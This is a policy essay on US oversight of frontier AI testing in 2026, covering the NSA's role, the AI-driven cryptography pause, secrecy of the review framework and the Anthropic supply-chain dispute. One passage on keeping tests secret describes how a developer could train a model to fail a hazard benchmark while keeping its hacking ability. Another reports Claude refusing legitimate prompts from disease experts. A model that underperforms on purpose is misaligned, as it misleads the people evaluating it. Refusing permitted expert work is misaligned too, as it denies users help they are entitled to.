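Two Microsoft researchers, Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson, pointed out this possibility in 2007. In 2013, documents leaked by Edward Snowden indicated that the NSA had created the generator and pushed it into the standard. According to Freedom Bunker's *It's About Keeping It From You* (2026), Reuters then reported that the NSA had paid the security company RSA $10 million to make Dual_EC the default in one of its products, RSA denied ever trying to weaken its products, and NIST withdrew the generator in 2014.

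Others could also exploit the hidden weakness. In 2015 Juniper Networks, which makes network equipment, found that intruders had tampered with its software. They had replaced Juniper's value of Q with another, which apparently let them read traffic the equipment was supposed to protect.

Dual_EC is relevant here because NIST, a civilian body, was in charge, and consulting the NSA, as a 1987 law required, still damaged its standard. After the affair, NIST's outside advisers told it to develop enough expertise of its own to reject the NSA's advice when necessary. The House went further in 2015, voting 383–43 for an amendment by Rep. Thomas Massie of Kentucky that would have stopped NIST from spending money on consulting the NSA or CIA to alter cryptographic standards. The final bill left it out. So if Commerce led testing, it would still be vulnerable to bad advice unless its staff could check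 that advice themselves.

Massie thinks AI will inevitably expose secret NSA backdoors. Critics have long suspected one in several widely used elliptic curves, which come from "seeds", long numbers that the NSA supplied without explanation for a standard adopted in 2000. They wondered whether the agency had tried seed after seed until it got curves with a weakness that only it knew about. Nobody has demonstrated a backdoor in those curves.

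The two cases suggest that suspicion of the NSA is reasonable but a poor way to judge any particular case. It took a leak to bear out the warning about Dual_EC. The agency could have ended the argument about the seeds at any time by explaining where they came from, provided that someone there still knew.

### The cryptography pause of 2026

By December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the cryptography that protects the internet. This was a different problem for the curves, unrelated to how the NSA chose them.

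Anthropic published this kind of work in July 2026. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* describes how researchers used Mythos Preview to weaken HAWK, a proposed method for digital signatures, and to improve attacks on a cut-down version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its type. Neither result affected any system in use.

The later findings were more serious. Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the NSA and CAISI that they were making much faster progress than expected, VandeHei reported. They hadn't broken the encryption, but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. The administration asked them to pause. Intelligence officials feared, among other things, that China would steal the work.

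The public learned of this in pieces:

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| October | Anthropic's cryptography work goes into a "holding pattern", according to one Reuters source |
| November | Google's cryptography research effectively stops |
| 30 November | The Information reports that OpenAI has paused work on possible breakthroughs. Anthropic publishes separate papers on lattice cryptography |
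| 2 December | The NSA tells operators of national security systems to speed up their move to new encryption |
| 3 December | The New York Times reports that the NSA asked for the pauses |
| 5 December | Anthropic and OpenAI issue a joint statement |
| 6 December | Reuters reports that the NSA is considering stricter rules |

The lattice papers caused some confusion because they concerned a different set of methods. Lattice problems are the basis of the main "post-quantum" standards, which NIST chose to withstand future quantum computers. According to Anthropic's announcement, quoted in thezvi's *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography*, the company's new attack needs a quantum computer and beats older methods only at key sizes much larger than anyone uses. More than 20 outside cryptographers agreed that the attack fell far short of breaking the standards. Anthropic published the lattice papers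 and withheld the more dangerous findings.

The NSA based its warning on the withheld findings. In a passage quoted in Tsai's *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (2026), it told operators to "immediately accelerate" the move to post-quantum methods and cited discoveries that AI companies had disclosed. Matthew Prince, the head of Cloudflare, who had been briefed, advised people to assume that the problem affected anything using RSA or elliptic curves, the two older methods behind most secure connections on the web. MeriTalk's *NSA Urges Immediate Post-Quantum Acceleration for National Security Systems* reports the advisory alongside a calmer public statement by three government bodies that there was no immediate, widespread threat. The White House's AI task force repeated that assessment when it met the companies the next day, CNA reported.

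Ollie Whitehouse, technical director of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, called the discovery behind the warning both new and valid, according to Head Topics' *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause AI cryptography research*. The same report says the NSA asked the two companies to limit such research to small, tightly defined teams that coordinated closely with the agency, rather than halt it entirely.

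In their joint statement, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) didn't mention the request. They said they had promptly reported the weaknesses, which had always existed and did not affect NIST's post-quantum standards. They had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping develop new attacks on widely used cryptography. They also planned to move their own systems to post-quantum methods by mid-2027, years earlier than they had intended.

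It is unclear whether the research had stopped. Khaleej Times' *Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat* (2026) took the statement to mean that the companies were still running encryption tests. Reuters' sources said all three companies had paused. Both could be right, since a company can keep testing what each new model can do after it stops trying to turn the results into working attacks. VandeHei wasn't sure that every company had complied.

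The proposals Reuters described would make the arrangement more permanent. The Block's *NSA weighs restrictions on AI-powered cryptography research* (2026) says they include security clearances for people in the industry who do sensitive cryptography work and limits on what commercial models can find. The NSA might also require a first look at any significant code-breaking result. Reuters couldn't establish whether the proposals would become binding rules or which agency would enforce them.

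#### Goldwasser's objection

Shafi Goldwasser of MIT, who won the Turing Award for her work on the foundations of cryptography, supports some of what the NSA is doing. She welcomes closer coordination among the companies, the security agencies and researchers (Goldwasser 2026, *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*). She also thinks that people who discover something that threatens systems in use should hold back the details while others prepare.

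But Goldwasser wants to slow the disclosure while the research continues. People trust a cryptographic method because many experts have tried to break it and failed, so stopping the attempts would remove the reason to trust it. She also doubts that mathematical discoveries can be kept inside one country or a few companies. She co-founded a company that sells encryption products, which gives her a commercial interest in the subject, though her argument doesn't depend on it.

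The best reply is that a finding can be stolen as soon as it exists, and replacing the world's encryption takes years. A pause leaves less to steal, but it doesn't stop a rival from making the same discovery independently, so its value depends on how far behind rivals are. If the gap is only a few months, as CAISI's hacking tests suggest for open-weight models, a short pause could still protect organisations that are moving as fast as Anthropic and OpenAI. A long pause would mostly leave American defenders knowing less than they could. However, hacking tests may be a bad guide to a model's skill at mathematics.

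#### What the NSA wanted from the pause

Much of what the NSA did looks like defence. It issued a public warning about the weaknesses sooner than even the companies had expected, though an agency that wanted to exploit them for as long as possible would have had a reason to say nothing.

The same conduct would also help the NSA spy. Most organisations will take years to change their encryption, and whoever has the method and enough computing power could read their messages in the meantime. The NSA warned in its advisory that adversaries were already storing encrypted data to decrypt later, and it can presumably do the same to them. There is no public evidence that it has used the new findings this way. But outsiders cannot check, and a pause would look the same to them whether it was requested for defence or for spying.

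Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of Ethereum, a cryptocurrency network that uses elliptic curves, complained of this problem. He said the network's security now depended on trusting that the AI companies and their "whisper networks" weren't hiding attacks. Giving the NSA a compulsory first look at models would make the problem worse, because the agency could learn of a weakness before anyone who would want to fix it. In this case the companies also told CAISI, so at least one civilian body knew.

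### The case for keeping both missions together

People who break into systems for a living are good at judging which flaws matter. Rudd told the Senate that the NSA's AI centre combines expertise in AI, cybersecurity and foreign intelligence, and the agency could lose some of the benefit if it separated them. VandeHei overstates this advantage by calling the NSA the only federal agency able to test the top models for dangerous abilities and handle a sudden encryption crisis. CAISI already tests top models, NIST runs the post-quantum standards that organisations are now hurrying to adopt, and outside cryptographers assessed the lattice papers within days. But no civilian body has the NSA's knowledge of how foreign services attack encrypted systems.

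The NSA also sometimes puts defense first and discloses flaws that would have been valuable for its spying. In January 2020 it told Microsoft about a serious flaw in how Windows checked digital certificates, which could have let an attacker pass off malicious software as genuine. Unusually, it took public credit for the report. One example doesn't show how the agency treats flaws that never become public.

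The strongest point in the NSA's favour is that a civilian tester would still have to ask for its help. If CAISI used a new model to find a worrying software flaw, it would want to ask the NSA whether foreign hackers were already exploiting it, which would reveal the flaw to the agency. Taking testing away from the NSA therefore wouldn't remove the conflict, though someone at Commerce would also know about the flaw and could object if it wasn't fixed. That seems to me a better reason to give a second agency the results than to shut the NSA out.

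### Safeguards that would reduce the conflict

The White House order contains very little on this subject. It never mentions the equities process.

| Safeguard | What the June 2026 order provides |
|---|---|
| Flaws found in testing go to the software's maker by a deadline, unless the equities board agrees to keep them | No such rule. The clearinghouse coordinates repairs, but agencies don't have to send it what they find |
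| A ban on using a model supplied for testing in spying or military operations | No ban. Access is subject to "use" requirements, which the order leaves to the framework |
| Separate staff for testing and spying | No requirement |
| A civilian agency receives the test results | No requirement. The NSA director consults CISA's director on designation, and developers may see assessments "as appropriate" |
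| Yearly public counts of flaws found, disclosed and kept | No requirement |

A disclosure deadline would probably do the most good, and it would only apply the charter's default to a new source of flaws. It would have to apply automatically, since the board couldn't discuss hundreds of flaws a month. The NSA could still ask to keep a few secret, but it would have to identify them to agencies that might object.

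Separate staff would help less, because the NSA's AI centre is already part of its cybersecurity directorate, away from the people who collect intelligence. Both groups still answer to the same director, who also runs Cyber Command.

Any of these rules would be stronger in a statute. The policy analyst Andi Wilson warned in FCW's *White House goes public with bug disclosure policy* (2017) that the new charter was "policy not law" and that any administration could change it at will. Senators had introduced a bill that May to write the process into law, but Congress didn't pass it. Six months after publishing the charter, the White House abolished the post of the official it had put in charge of the process, leaving the job to whoever took over that official's duties.

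The unpublished framework may already limit operational use. It reportedly requires detailed logs of everyone who uses a model during the review. If someone outside the NSA could read those logs, a ban on operational use would be fairly easy to enforce.

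## Who can check the NSA's decisions?

A log of who used a model is only a safeguard if someone outside the NSA can read it. The bigger decisions under the June order also need outside checks: setting the threshold, designating a model and choosing trusted partners. Outsiders can't see the reasons for any of them, and the order provides no way to appeal. Congress, inspectors general and the courts can each look into parts of the programme, but because it is voluntary, they have less to work with than they would under ordinary regulation.

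### The threshold and the label

Koopman complained that the NSA applies the covered label through a classified benchmark "you can't see or contest", Breaking Defense reported. A developer can't show that the NSA scored its model wrongly, and may never learn the score.

The label carries no penalty under the order, but the export controls on Mythos and Fable give a developer good reason to worry about what officials might do with a secret finding that its model is a powerful hacking tool.

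The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA director both sets the standard and judges models against it, with no qualified outsider to catch mistakes. This slightly overstates the director's control, because the Treasury and CISA help design the benchmark. But they may not be much of a check. The Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) points out that the administration had cut CISA's staff by a third, and that the Treasury knows about threats to banks but lacks the expertise to lead on AI.

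The mistakes could be mundane. Mythos Preview, for example, was still improving when it reached the UK institute's token limit. If the NSA's benchmark has a lower limit, the agency could clear a model that would cross the threshold with more tokens. Outside researchers would probably spot this quickly if the method were published, but they can't if it is classified.

Federal agencies usually publish a proposed standard and take comments before adopting it. The law firm Ropes & Gray notes that the classified criteria will not go through this process, and that developers may not know in advance whether their models qualify.

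### Who gets a model early

Until the summer of 2026, AI companies picked their own early customers. Anthropic chose the Glasswing partners, and OpenAI had a similar programme called Daybreak. In July, two people familiar with the matter told CNBC that the administration was now dictating who got new models (*The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models*, reprinted by ChinaTechNews, 2026). One of them said the government would have to explicitly approve the partners for future rollouts. A White House official denied that the government approved releases and said the companies alone decided their "timing and scope".

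The government's own records fit the sources' account better than they fit the denial. Protect Democracy, a nonprofit that works against authoritarian government, sued under the Freedom of Information Act for the framework and the names of the partners. In October the government withheld all the records but described them. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) reports that 28 of the 30 records are messages to AI companies, identifying trusted partners whom the government had cleared for early access to a covered model. The government said the partners came from confidential customer lists submitted to the Office of the National Cyber Director.

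So a company apparently proposes customers, and the government tells it which ones are cleared. This fits the joint selection in the order and leaves the companies some say, but it is hard to reconcile with the claim that they alone decide the scope of a release.

The earliest message is from 25 June, the day before OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to trusted partners and more than a month before the deadline for defining a covered model. Either officials were clearing partners for "covered" models before settling the definition, or whoever described the records in October used the term loosely. The descriptions are therefore weak evidence that the NSA director has formally designated any model.

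Similarly, in June, after the export controls took Anthropic's Mythos 5 offline, the government first restored access only for organisations that agencies had designated as trusted partners, according to Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026). Neither the partners' names nor the selection criteria are public.

Being left out of early access can be expensive for a company. A bank with access can repair its systems while a rival has to wait without knowing why. Ropes & Gray warns that the scheme could create tiers of companies, some with preferential access to the best models.

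Juan Londoño of the libertarian Cato Institute called the NSA director's power a "dangerous precedent" that could let the government "weaponize" the policy against companies it is clashing with, such as Anthropic (O'Brien, 2026, *Trump killed his own AI order, then quietly signed another one*). He still thought the order was a step in the right direction.

The fear is plausible, because a federal judge had already found that the Defense Department's labelling of Anthropic as a supply chain risk was an unconstitutional abuse of executive power, as the Brennan Center recounts. There is no public evidence that officials have used the covered label or the partner list in the same way. But such evidence would be very hard to find, because outsiders couldn't tell whether a company's partners were rejected out of spite or for good reasons. The partner list is easier to abuse than the label, because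 the NSA has to measure a model before labelling it, while nobody has published any test for being a trusted partner.

### The halt to CAISI's reports

CAISI's public reports gave outsiders a rough way to check the NSA's work. If CAISI showed that a new American model was better than Mythos at building attacks, people could ask whether the NSA had designated it, and if not, why not.

Within about a week of the order, National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross and other officials told CAISI to stop publishing its model assessments while the government carried out the order. The Wall Street Journal broke the story, which also ran in the Hindustan Times as *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. Some officials were upset with Cairncross because they thought the order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing. The Journal's sources also said the White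 House had CAISI take down its May announcement about the three new testing agreements. A White House spokeswoman replied that the whole administration was working closely together and that Cairncross was doing excellent work.

Sen. Ted Budd, a North Carolina Republican, objected on 26 June. In a letter released by Senator Budd's office (2026), he asked Cairncross and science adviser Michael Kratsios to let CAISI keep working alongside the security agencies and publish its research where possible. Budd did not oppose the NSA's role and praised its "world-class cybersecurity expertise". He argued that published findings help other researchers, and cited CAISI's warning to American businesses about security flaws in DeepSeek's models. Neither official appears to have answered him publicly.

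The July reports on GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 suggest that the halt either had exceptions or lapsed for a while. Both models were Chinese, and the results made American models look good. The Associated Press reported that by November CAISI had stopped publishing its research. In August, Congress had started asking why, and the White House didn't respond to the AP's specific questions about the centre. Some public evidence remains, because the UK institute has published its own results on American and Chinese models this year.

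Amos Toh, a lawyer at the Brennan Center, told the Associated Press that the administration was presenting model safety as a national security matter that needs secrecy, and that this overshadows AI's risks to consumers, privacy and civil rights. He considers these decisions "of immense public consequence" and thinks officials should explain them in public.

Secrecy only partly explains that neglect, since civil rights had already dropped off CAISI's list of risks in 2025, a year before the NSA got its role. But Toh is right that the new scheme does nothing to bring them back. The order has the NSA and its partners measure hacking ability, so a hospital couldn't learn whether a model leaks patients' records even if all the results were published.

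### The lawsuit over the framework

The government has fought to keep the framework secret. Protect Democracy requested it on 7 August and sued on 1 September. The first batch of records was 132 pages, almost entirely blacked out, which Marcus (2026) joked about in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*.

Protect Democracy then narrowed its request to the framework's text, the identities of the trusted partners, the terms for joining Gold Eagle and the legal authority for both programmes. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the two sides had reached an agreement in September. On 30 October the government nonetheless withheld all 30 records it had found, which total 60 pages. The framework is a seven-page Word document dated 31 July.

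The government's grounds include Exemption 1 of the Freedom of Information Act, which applies only to properly classified information. But in August a White House official described the framework as unclassified. Officials may have classified it since then, which the rules allow even after someone has requested a document, if a senior official directs it. They may also have decided that the text reveals more about the secret benchmark than they first thought.

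Another ground for withholding records is the 2015 law on sharing cybersecurity information, which protects threat indicators and defensive measures that companies give the government. A customer list doesn't obviously fit that description, and a framework written by officials fits it even less. The government has a better argument for withholding the customer lists as confidential business information.

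It also claims the presidential communications privilege. Courts have treated that privilege as harder to overcome than others, according to CBS News' *Justice Department withholds memo on Qatari-donated Air Force One, invoking presidential privilege*.

A judge can order an agency to release records it has improperly withheld. Even when an exemption applies, the agency must release any part that it can reasonably separate from the protected material, as the federal district court in Colorado explained in an unrelated case. The government says none of the 60 pages contains such a part. That is a strong claim, because officials have already explained the rules to some of the country's largest companies. As of early November, Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on the claim.

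### What has to stay secret

There is a strong case for keeping some of this secret, starting with the test questions. Developers usually have a reason to train on published tests to raise their scores, but a company that wanted to avoid designation could train its model to fail them while keeping most of its hacking ability. Even knowing the exact pass mark would help such a company, because it could aim just below it.

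Test results can also help attackers. If a report showed that a model reliably gets past a certain kind of network defence, criminals would know which model to steal and which networks to use it against. Foreign intelligence services would also get a good idea of what the NSA finds difficult.

Companies also share more when they can do so in confidence. Anthropic and OpenAI might have been slower to report their cryptography findings if the details could have ended up in a public file. The names of trusted partners with access to an unreleased hacking model are also sensitive, because someone trying to steal the model could use them to choose targets.

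Semafor's *The White House maintains a little obscurity for AI security* adds that the review is mainly about giving the government a head start, including in offensive hacking, which officials would want to keep private anyway. The columnist concedes that nobody approves drugs or tests cars by secret methods. But a drug regulator tells the public what is safe to take. The purpose of the NSA's benchmark is narrower: to warn the government of what is coming, which can be useful even if the public never sees the warning.

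These are all reasons to protect the contents of the tests and what companies hand over, but they don't explain why a developer can't know how long a review may last. *The White House’s Secret AI Testing Framework Threatens Trust and Innovation*, a commentary in Homeland Security News Wire, accepts that officials must hide details that could help an attacker, but says there is no justification for hiding the definition of a covered model or the evaluation criteria.

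Export controls show that the government can publish rules without revealing its methods of assessment. De Mooy points out that for decades it has published technical limits, such as the length of encryption keys, while classifying those methods. A company could work out whether the rules applied to its product without learning how the government would attack it.

Hacking ability is harder to quantify than key length. Still, officials could announce that they will review any model that can take over a small company network without human help, while keeping their test networks secret. Most developers could then predict whether their models would be reviewed, except those whose models are close to the threshold.

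| Information | Does it need to be secret? |
|---|---|
| Test tasks and answers | Yes, or developers can train on them |
| Unrepaired flaws found in testing | Yes, until users have had time to install a fix |
| Exact pass mark | Probably, because companies could aim just below it |
| Names of trusted partners | Perhaps until the model's public release |
| Kinds of ability that lead to designation | No |
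| Criteria for choosing partners | No |
| Time limits and any right of appeal | No |
| Yearly counts of models reviewed, with the outcomes | No |

Most of what critics want is in the last four rows. Protect Democracy says in its complaint that it isn't seeking the classified benchmark or threshold.

### Congress

The House and Senate intelligence committees are the outside bodies best placed to examine the NSA's work. Their members can see classified information, and the law requires intelligence agencies to keep the committees "fully and currently informed" of intelligence activities. People could disagree about whether testing an American company's product counts as an intelligence activity. The committees also can't easily tell the public what they learn.

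Even Sen. Mark Warner, vice chairman of the Senate committee, seems to have had trouble finding out what the policy was. On 3 August he and four other Democrats asked the administration to explain how it limits access to advanced models, according to MeriTalk's *Senate Democrats Seek Answers on White House AI Model Oversight*. They asked for an unclassified answer within 30 days, with a classified annex if necessary, and warned that a "black-box" process could push customers towards Chinese models. Warner may have known more than he could say and wanted a public answer. But Protect Democracy's complaint, filed four weeks later, alleged that Congress still hadn't seen the rules.

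A senator in the minority can write letters but can't issue a subpoena alone. CBS News reports that Democrats take power in January. A committee majority could then demand the framework, though the White House might refuse.

Congress has little financial leverage, because the order came with no new money to withhold. It has more leverage over Gold Eagle, because the clearinghouse relies on liability protections that Congress has to renew. They lapsed for about six weeks in the autumn of 2025, and Congress has extended them twice since. According to the complaint, an official admitted at the launch that the effort would be "fundamentally challenged" without another renewal. The NSA's tests don't appear to depend on those protections.

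### Inspectors general

The NSA and the Defense Department each have an inspector general, an internal watchdog who can read classified files and interview staff. Either inspector general could find out whether the NSA applied its threshold consistently or used a test model for spying. They can investigate even if no company has suffered legal harm, which makes them well suited to a voluntary programme.

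Inspectors general can't reverse a decision, and they depend on the goodwill of the people they investigate. The defence secretary can stop the Defence Department's inspector general from pursuing some intelligence matters, but must tell Congress why. Trump dismissed that inspector general in January 2025, along with more than a dozen others.

Oversight also has a gap where favouritism is most likely. The Office of the National Cyber Director, which received the companies' customer lists, is part of the Executive Office of the President and has no inspector general. The Government Accountability Office, which works for Congress, can audit the office but would need its cooperation to do so quickly.

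### The courts

A company that wanted to challenge the covered label would first have to persuade a judge to hear the case. Courts normally review an agency's decision only if it is final and has legal consequences, and the label has none by itself. The company could argue that the label exposes it to export controls, but a judge might rule that it can't sue until the government imposes them.

An organisation left off the partner list would have an even weaker case, because it never had a right to the model and the developer could have turned it down for any reason. It would probably also struggle to learn who had rejected it, and Protect Democracy writes that courts "cannot review action they cannot identify."

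Judges can do much more when the government compels something, as the ruling on Anthropic's supply chain label shows, because requests give them less to review. When the government relies on requests, a developer's main protection is its freedom to refuse, and refusing is harder when the government is also a customer.

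## What changes when the tester is also a customer?

The Defense Department and the intelligence agencies buy frontier models for their own work, such as analysing intelligence and finding weaknesses in foreign networks. Before using a model, they check that it does the job, whereas the June order's tests are meant to find out how dangerous its hacking ability is. Skill at writing attack code would please a buyer but worry a safety tester, who might prefer a model that refuses to write it even if the buyer would not.

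In *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California describes how the department tests as a buyer. The department and its cloud providers evaluate each new version of Anthropic's Claude before approving it for operations. They give it prompts that resemble real work and compare its answers with baseline results and people's answers. Anthropic doesn't run or supervise these tests.

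### What NSPM-11 requires

Trump signed NSPM-11 three days after the June order. It covers agencies mainly as users of AI:

| Section | Requirement |
|---|---|
| 2(a) | Give national security staff the most advanced models "without delay" |
| 2(b) and 4(a) | Use several suppliers, and update purchasing rules by 3 October so that new models arrive quickly |
| 2(c) | Ensure that no company can disable, degrade or materially change a system without the government's knowledge and approval |
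| 3(b) | End contracts with companies whose repeated conduct is inconsistent with these policies |
| 4(c) | Help willing companies protect their models |
| 5(f) | Have the NSA and the Director of National Intelligence propose standard tests for national security AI by 3 October |

The demand for several suppliers comes from a fear of dependence. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved*, Vinh Nguyen, formerly the NSA's chief responsible AI officer, writes that the United States can't replicate this technology or easily give it up.

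The termination clause also covers subcontractors. Agency heads can grant exceptions of up to a year, including for "test and evaluation arrangements", so an agency could drop a company as a supplier and still test its models. The law firm Crowell & Moring expects the memorandum's policies to become contract terms (*National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement*, 2026).

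Under section 4(c), the NSA works with the Defense and Energy departments and the Director of National Intelligence to protect AI companies. The agencies can share intelligence about threats, help vet employees and help strengthen data centres. Security reviews put Anthropic and OpenAI at or below the third of five levels on a scale from the research organisation RAND, according to a Financial Times report summarised by Gupta in *OpenAI and Anthropic systems vulnerable to Chinese and other government hackers*. Security at that level may stop criminals but not a state such as China. This weakness is a good reason for the NSA to work closely with developers even if it never uses their models.

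The memorandum is addressed to 15 officials: the heads of State, Treasury, Defense, Justice, Energy, Homeland Security, the CIA, the FBI, the White House budget office and the Office of Personnel Management, plus the Director of National Intelligence, the National Cyber Director and three presidential assistants. The Secretary of Commerce isn't among them, and the text gives Commerce no task. The NSA director isn't an addressee either, but has a role in five provisions.

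Leaving Commerce out of a memorandum about military and intelligence use makes some sense. But NSPM-11 also rescinded National Security Memorandum 25, which had made Commerce the developers' main contact and required other agencies to send it their test results. The new memorandum has no similar requirement. CAISI can still test under its own agreements, but NSPM-11 doesn't entitle it to learn what the NSA finds.

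### The dispute with Anthropic

Anthropic was already a trusted supplier when its dispute with the Defense Department began. Defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the department signed a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million with the company. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, Anthropic's terms allowed offensive hacking and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but not mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare.

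That autumn, the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the department's AI platform. The department demanded that Anthropic make Claude available "for all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but refused to drop those two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and that surveillance law hadn't kept up with what AI can do.

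On 24 February 2026 Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, the department would label it a supply chain risk, or might get Claude without the restrictions by using the Defense Production Act, a law for compelling companies to supply the military. Judge Lin later noted that the second threat implied Anthropic was essential to national security, not a danger to it.

Amodei refused on 26 February. The next day Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, but gave departments such as Defense six months to phase it out. Hegseth told military contractors to end all business with the company, including business unrelated to defence.

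Hegseth signed the formal designation on 3 March. It rested largely on a four-page memo by Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering. The day after Hegseth signed, Michael sent Amodei new contract language and wrote that they were "very close".

The department had used two laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts. They reached opposite results:

| | Federal district court in California | Federal appeals court in Washington (D.C. Circuit) |
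|---|---|---|
| Law | Section 3252, on defence purchasing | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act |
| Whose conduct counts | An "adversary" who may sabotage or subvert a system | "Any person" who may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product |
| First ruling | Blocked the designation in March | Refused to suspend the designation on 8 April |
| Main ruling | Unlawful (27 August) | Lawful, by two votes to one (25 September) |
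| Why the department acted | To punish Anthropic for criticising it | Because of a contract dispute |

The appeals court accepted that Anthropic might have good intentions, but the majority held that Anthropic had manipulated the product by training Claude to refuse certain tasks, whatever its motive. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* points out that on this reading, an ordinary software supplier could be a risk because it can send updates or cut off a customer who doesn't pay. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, warning that the government could label any contractor a risk for enforcing restrictions officials dislike.

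Michael's email fits both courts' accounts of why the department acted. It makes it hard to believe that the department really feared sabotage, but it also suggests that agreement on the contract would have ended the dispute.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The government opposed the request on 18 November, as Foretek reported in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (2026). Meanwhile, the department can keep removing Claude from its systems and stop contractors from using it in defence work. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) notes that the ruling doesn't bar Anthropic from the rest of the government.

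The Department of War found other suppliers. In May it announced agreements with SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle to put their AI on its classified networks for "lawful operational use". *The War Department Announces Agreements with Leading AI Companies* presents the range of suppliers as a way to avoid depending on a single company. At least three of the eight (OpenAI, Google and Microsoft) also have testing agreements with CAISI.

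The NSA went on using Anthropic's technology anyway. In April, Axios's *NSA using Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* cited two sources who said the agency had Mythos Preview, one of whom said others in the Defense Department were using it too. The six-month phase-out may have allowed this, though it's odd to take on a new model while removing the old ones. On 3 June, a day after Trump signed the June order, the department reaffirmed the designation, according to Foretek's *Anthropic Files Protective Appeal Of Pentagon Designation* (2026).

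### Contracts and voluntary access

The department's power over Anthropic went well beyond its own $200 million agreement. Anthropic told the California court that if the original measures took effect, its revenue from defence contractors and related clients would fall by 50–100%. It expected to lose several billion dollars in 2026, because contractors would have to drop Claude to keep their military work.

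Anthropic still kept its two restrictions. By September its reported valuation had passed $900 billion, which the appeals court mentioned when it doubted the harm to the company's reputation. A smaller developer that relied on federal customers would find it much harder to keep such restrictions.

The June order doesn't tie early access to contracts, and NSPM-11 doesn't require companies to hand over unreleased models. But a developer that repeatedly refused the NSA early access might worry that officials would call the refusals a "pattern of conduct" inconsistent with the policy. The government could already end most contracts for its own convenience, but NSPM-11 adds an instruction to do so on grounds broad enough to make a cautious company cooperate.

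The appeals court's ruling could also discourage safety fixes. For example, CAISI might find that a model will help almost anyone attack a power grid, and the developer might then train it to refuse. If the Defense Department wants the model for that kind of operation, the fix could become evidence of a supply chain risk. The court cited earlier refusals by Claude even though Anthropic had since resolved them, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). Developers can partly avoid this problem by making separate versions, as Anthropic did with Claude Gov, its models for national security users.

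### What a developer will tell a customer

A developer has reason to be careful about what it tells a tester that also buys its models. It could lose a sale by admitting a fault, and officials may want to use an impressive new hacking ability that it demonstrates. There is little direct evidence of how often these concerns lead companies to withhold information.

The Anthropic dispute shows how a customer can use a supplier's words against it. According to Michael, Anthropic's leaders said in December 2025 that the department would have to call them in real time for permission to make an exception to one of the restrictions. Judge Lin described this as an offer to allow exceptions, but Michael described it in his memo as a demand for an "approval role" in operational decisions. He also held it against the company that an executive had questioned how the military used Claude in an operation,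 although Amodei had confirmed before the designation that Anthropic had no objection. After this, a sensible lawyer would tell a developer's staff to say less to the department, including to its testers.

But Anthropic kept sharing what it knew. It briefed senior officials on Mythos within about five weeks of the designation, and it later took its cryptography findings to the NSA, as did OpenAI. So companies still seem willing to report major discoveries. They may be less open about smaller doubts that would help a tester, such as a test result they can't explain, because those are awkward to discuss with a buyer.

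### How a customer judges risk

Wanting to use a model could bias a tester in either direction. An agency in a hurry might overlook signs that a model is hard to control. NSPM-11 adds to the pressure to move quickly because it dropped its predecessor's layers of review before deployment, according to Small Wars Journal (2026), though it still requires testing. But an agency that wants early access also has a reason to set the hacking threshold low, so that more models qualify.

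Military users also accept risks that a civilian tester might not. According to Axios, Cyber Command's Novotny told a panel that, at some scale, the military's purpose is "to be less secure and a little bit more dangerous". That view is a poor basis for deciding when a bank should get the same model, though it may be reasonable for a commander choosing a weapon.

Michael's memo is the clearest example of buying and risk assessment getting mixed up. He wrote that Anthropic had gone from a manageable problem to an unacceptable threat during the contract negotiation. The government later conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. The department could test each version before using it, but it didn't explain in the record it gave the court why those tests wouldn't catch a hidden fault. It based its assessment on the company's conduct instead.

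Michael doesn't work for the NSA, whose staff were evidently happy to use Mythos. But the June order formally assigns the agency's testing tasks to Hegseth, who signed the designation.

The dispute also affected Commerce, where Burns lost his job running CAISI because he had worked for Anthropic. Putting a civilian agency in charge of testing removes one motive for bias, the wish to use the model, but it doesn't protect testers from a president who is angry with the developer.

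### What users notice that testers miss

The best argument for involving customers is that they find faults nobody thought to test for. In 2025, staff at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention found that the ordinary commercial version of Claude refused some of their prompts. Anthropic worked with the government to fix the problem. CAISI's safeguard tests would probably not reveal this, because they measure whether a model refuses malicious requests, not whether it also refuses legitimate requests from disease experts.

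Cyber Command has similar knowledge of its own work. Novotny said that if his staff trained a model to hack an entire country, they would know to consider hospitals and schools, and would check that it did what they intended. A benchmark such as ExploitBench measures whether a model can break a program, but not whether it would choose the right target.

These are good reasons for users to report what they find to the testers, but weaker reasons to put a user in charge of testing, especially before release, because many such faults appear only after months of ordinary use.

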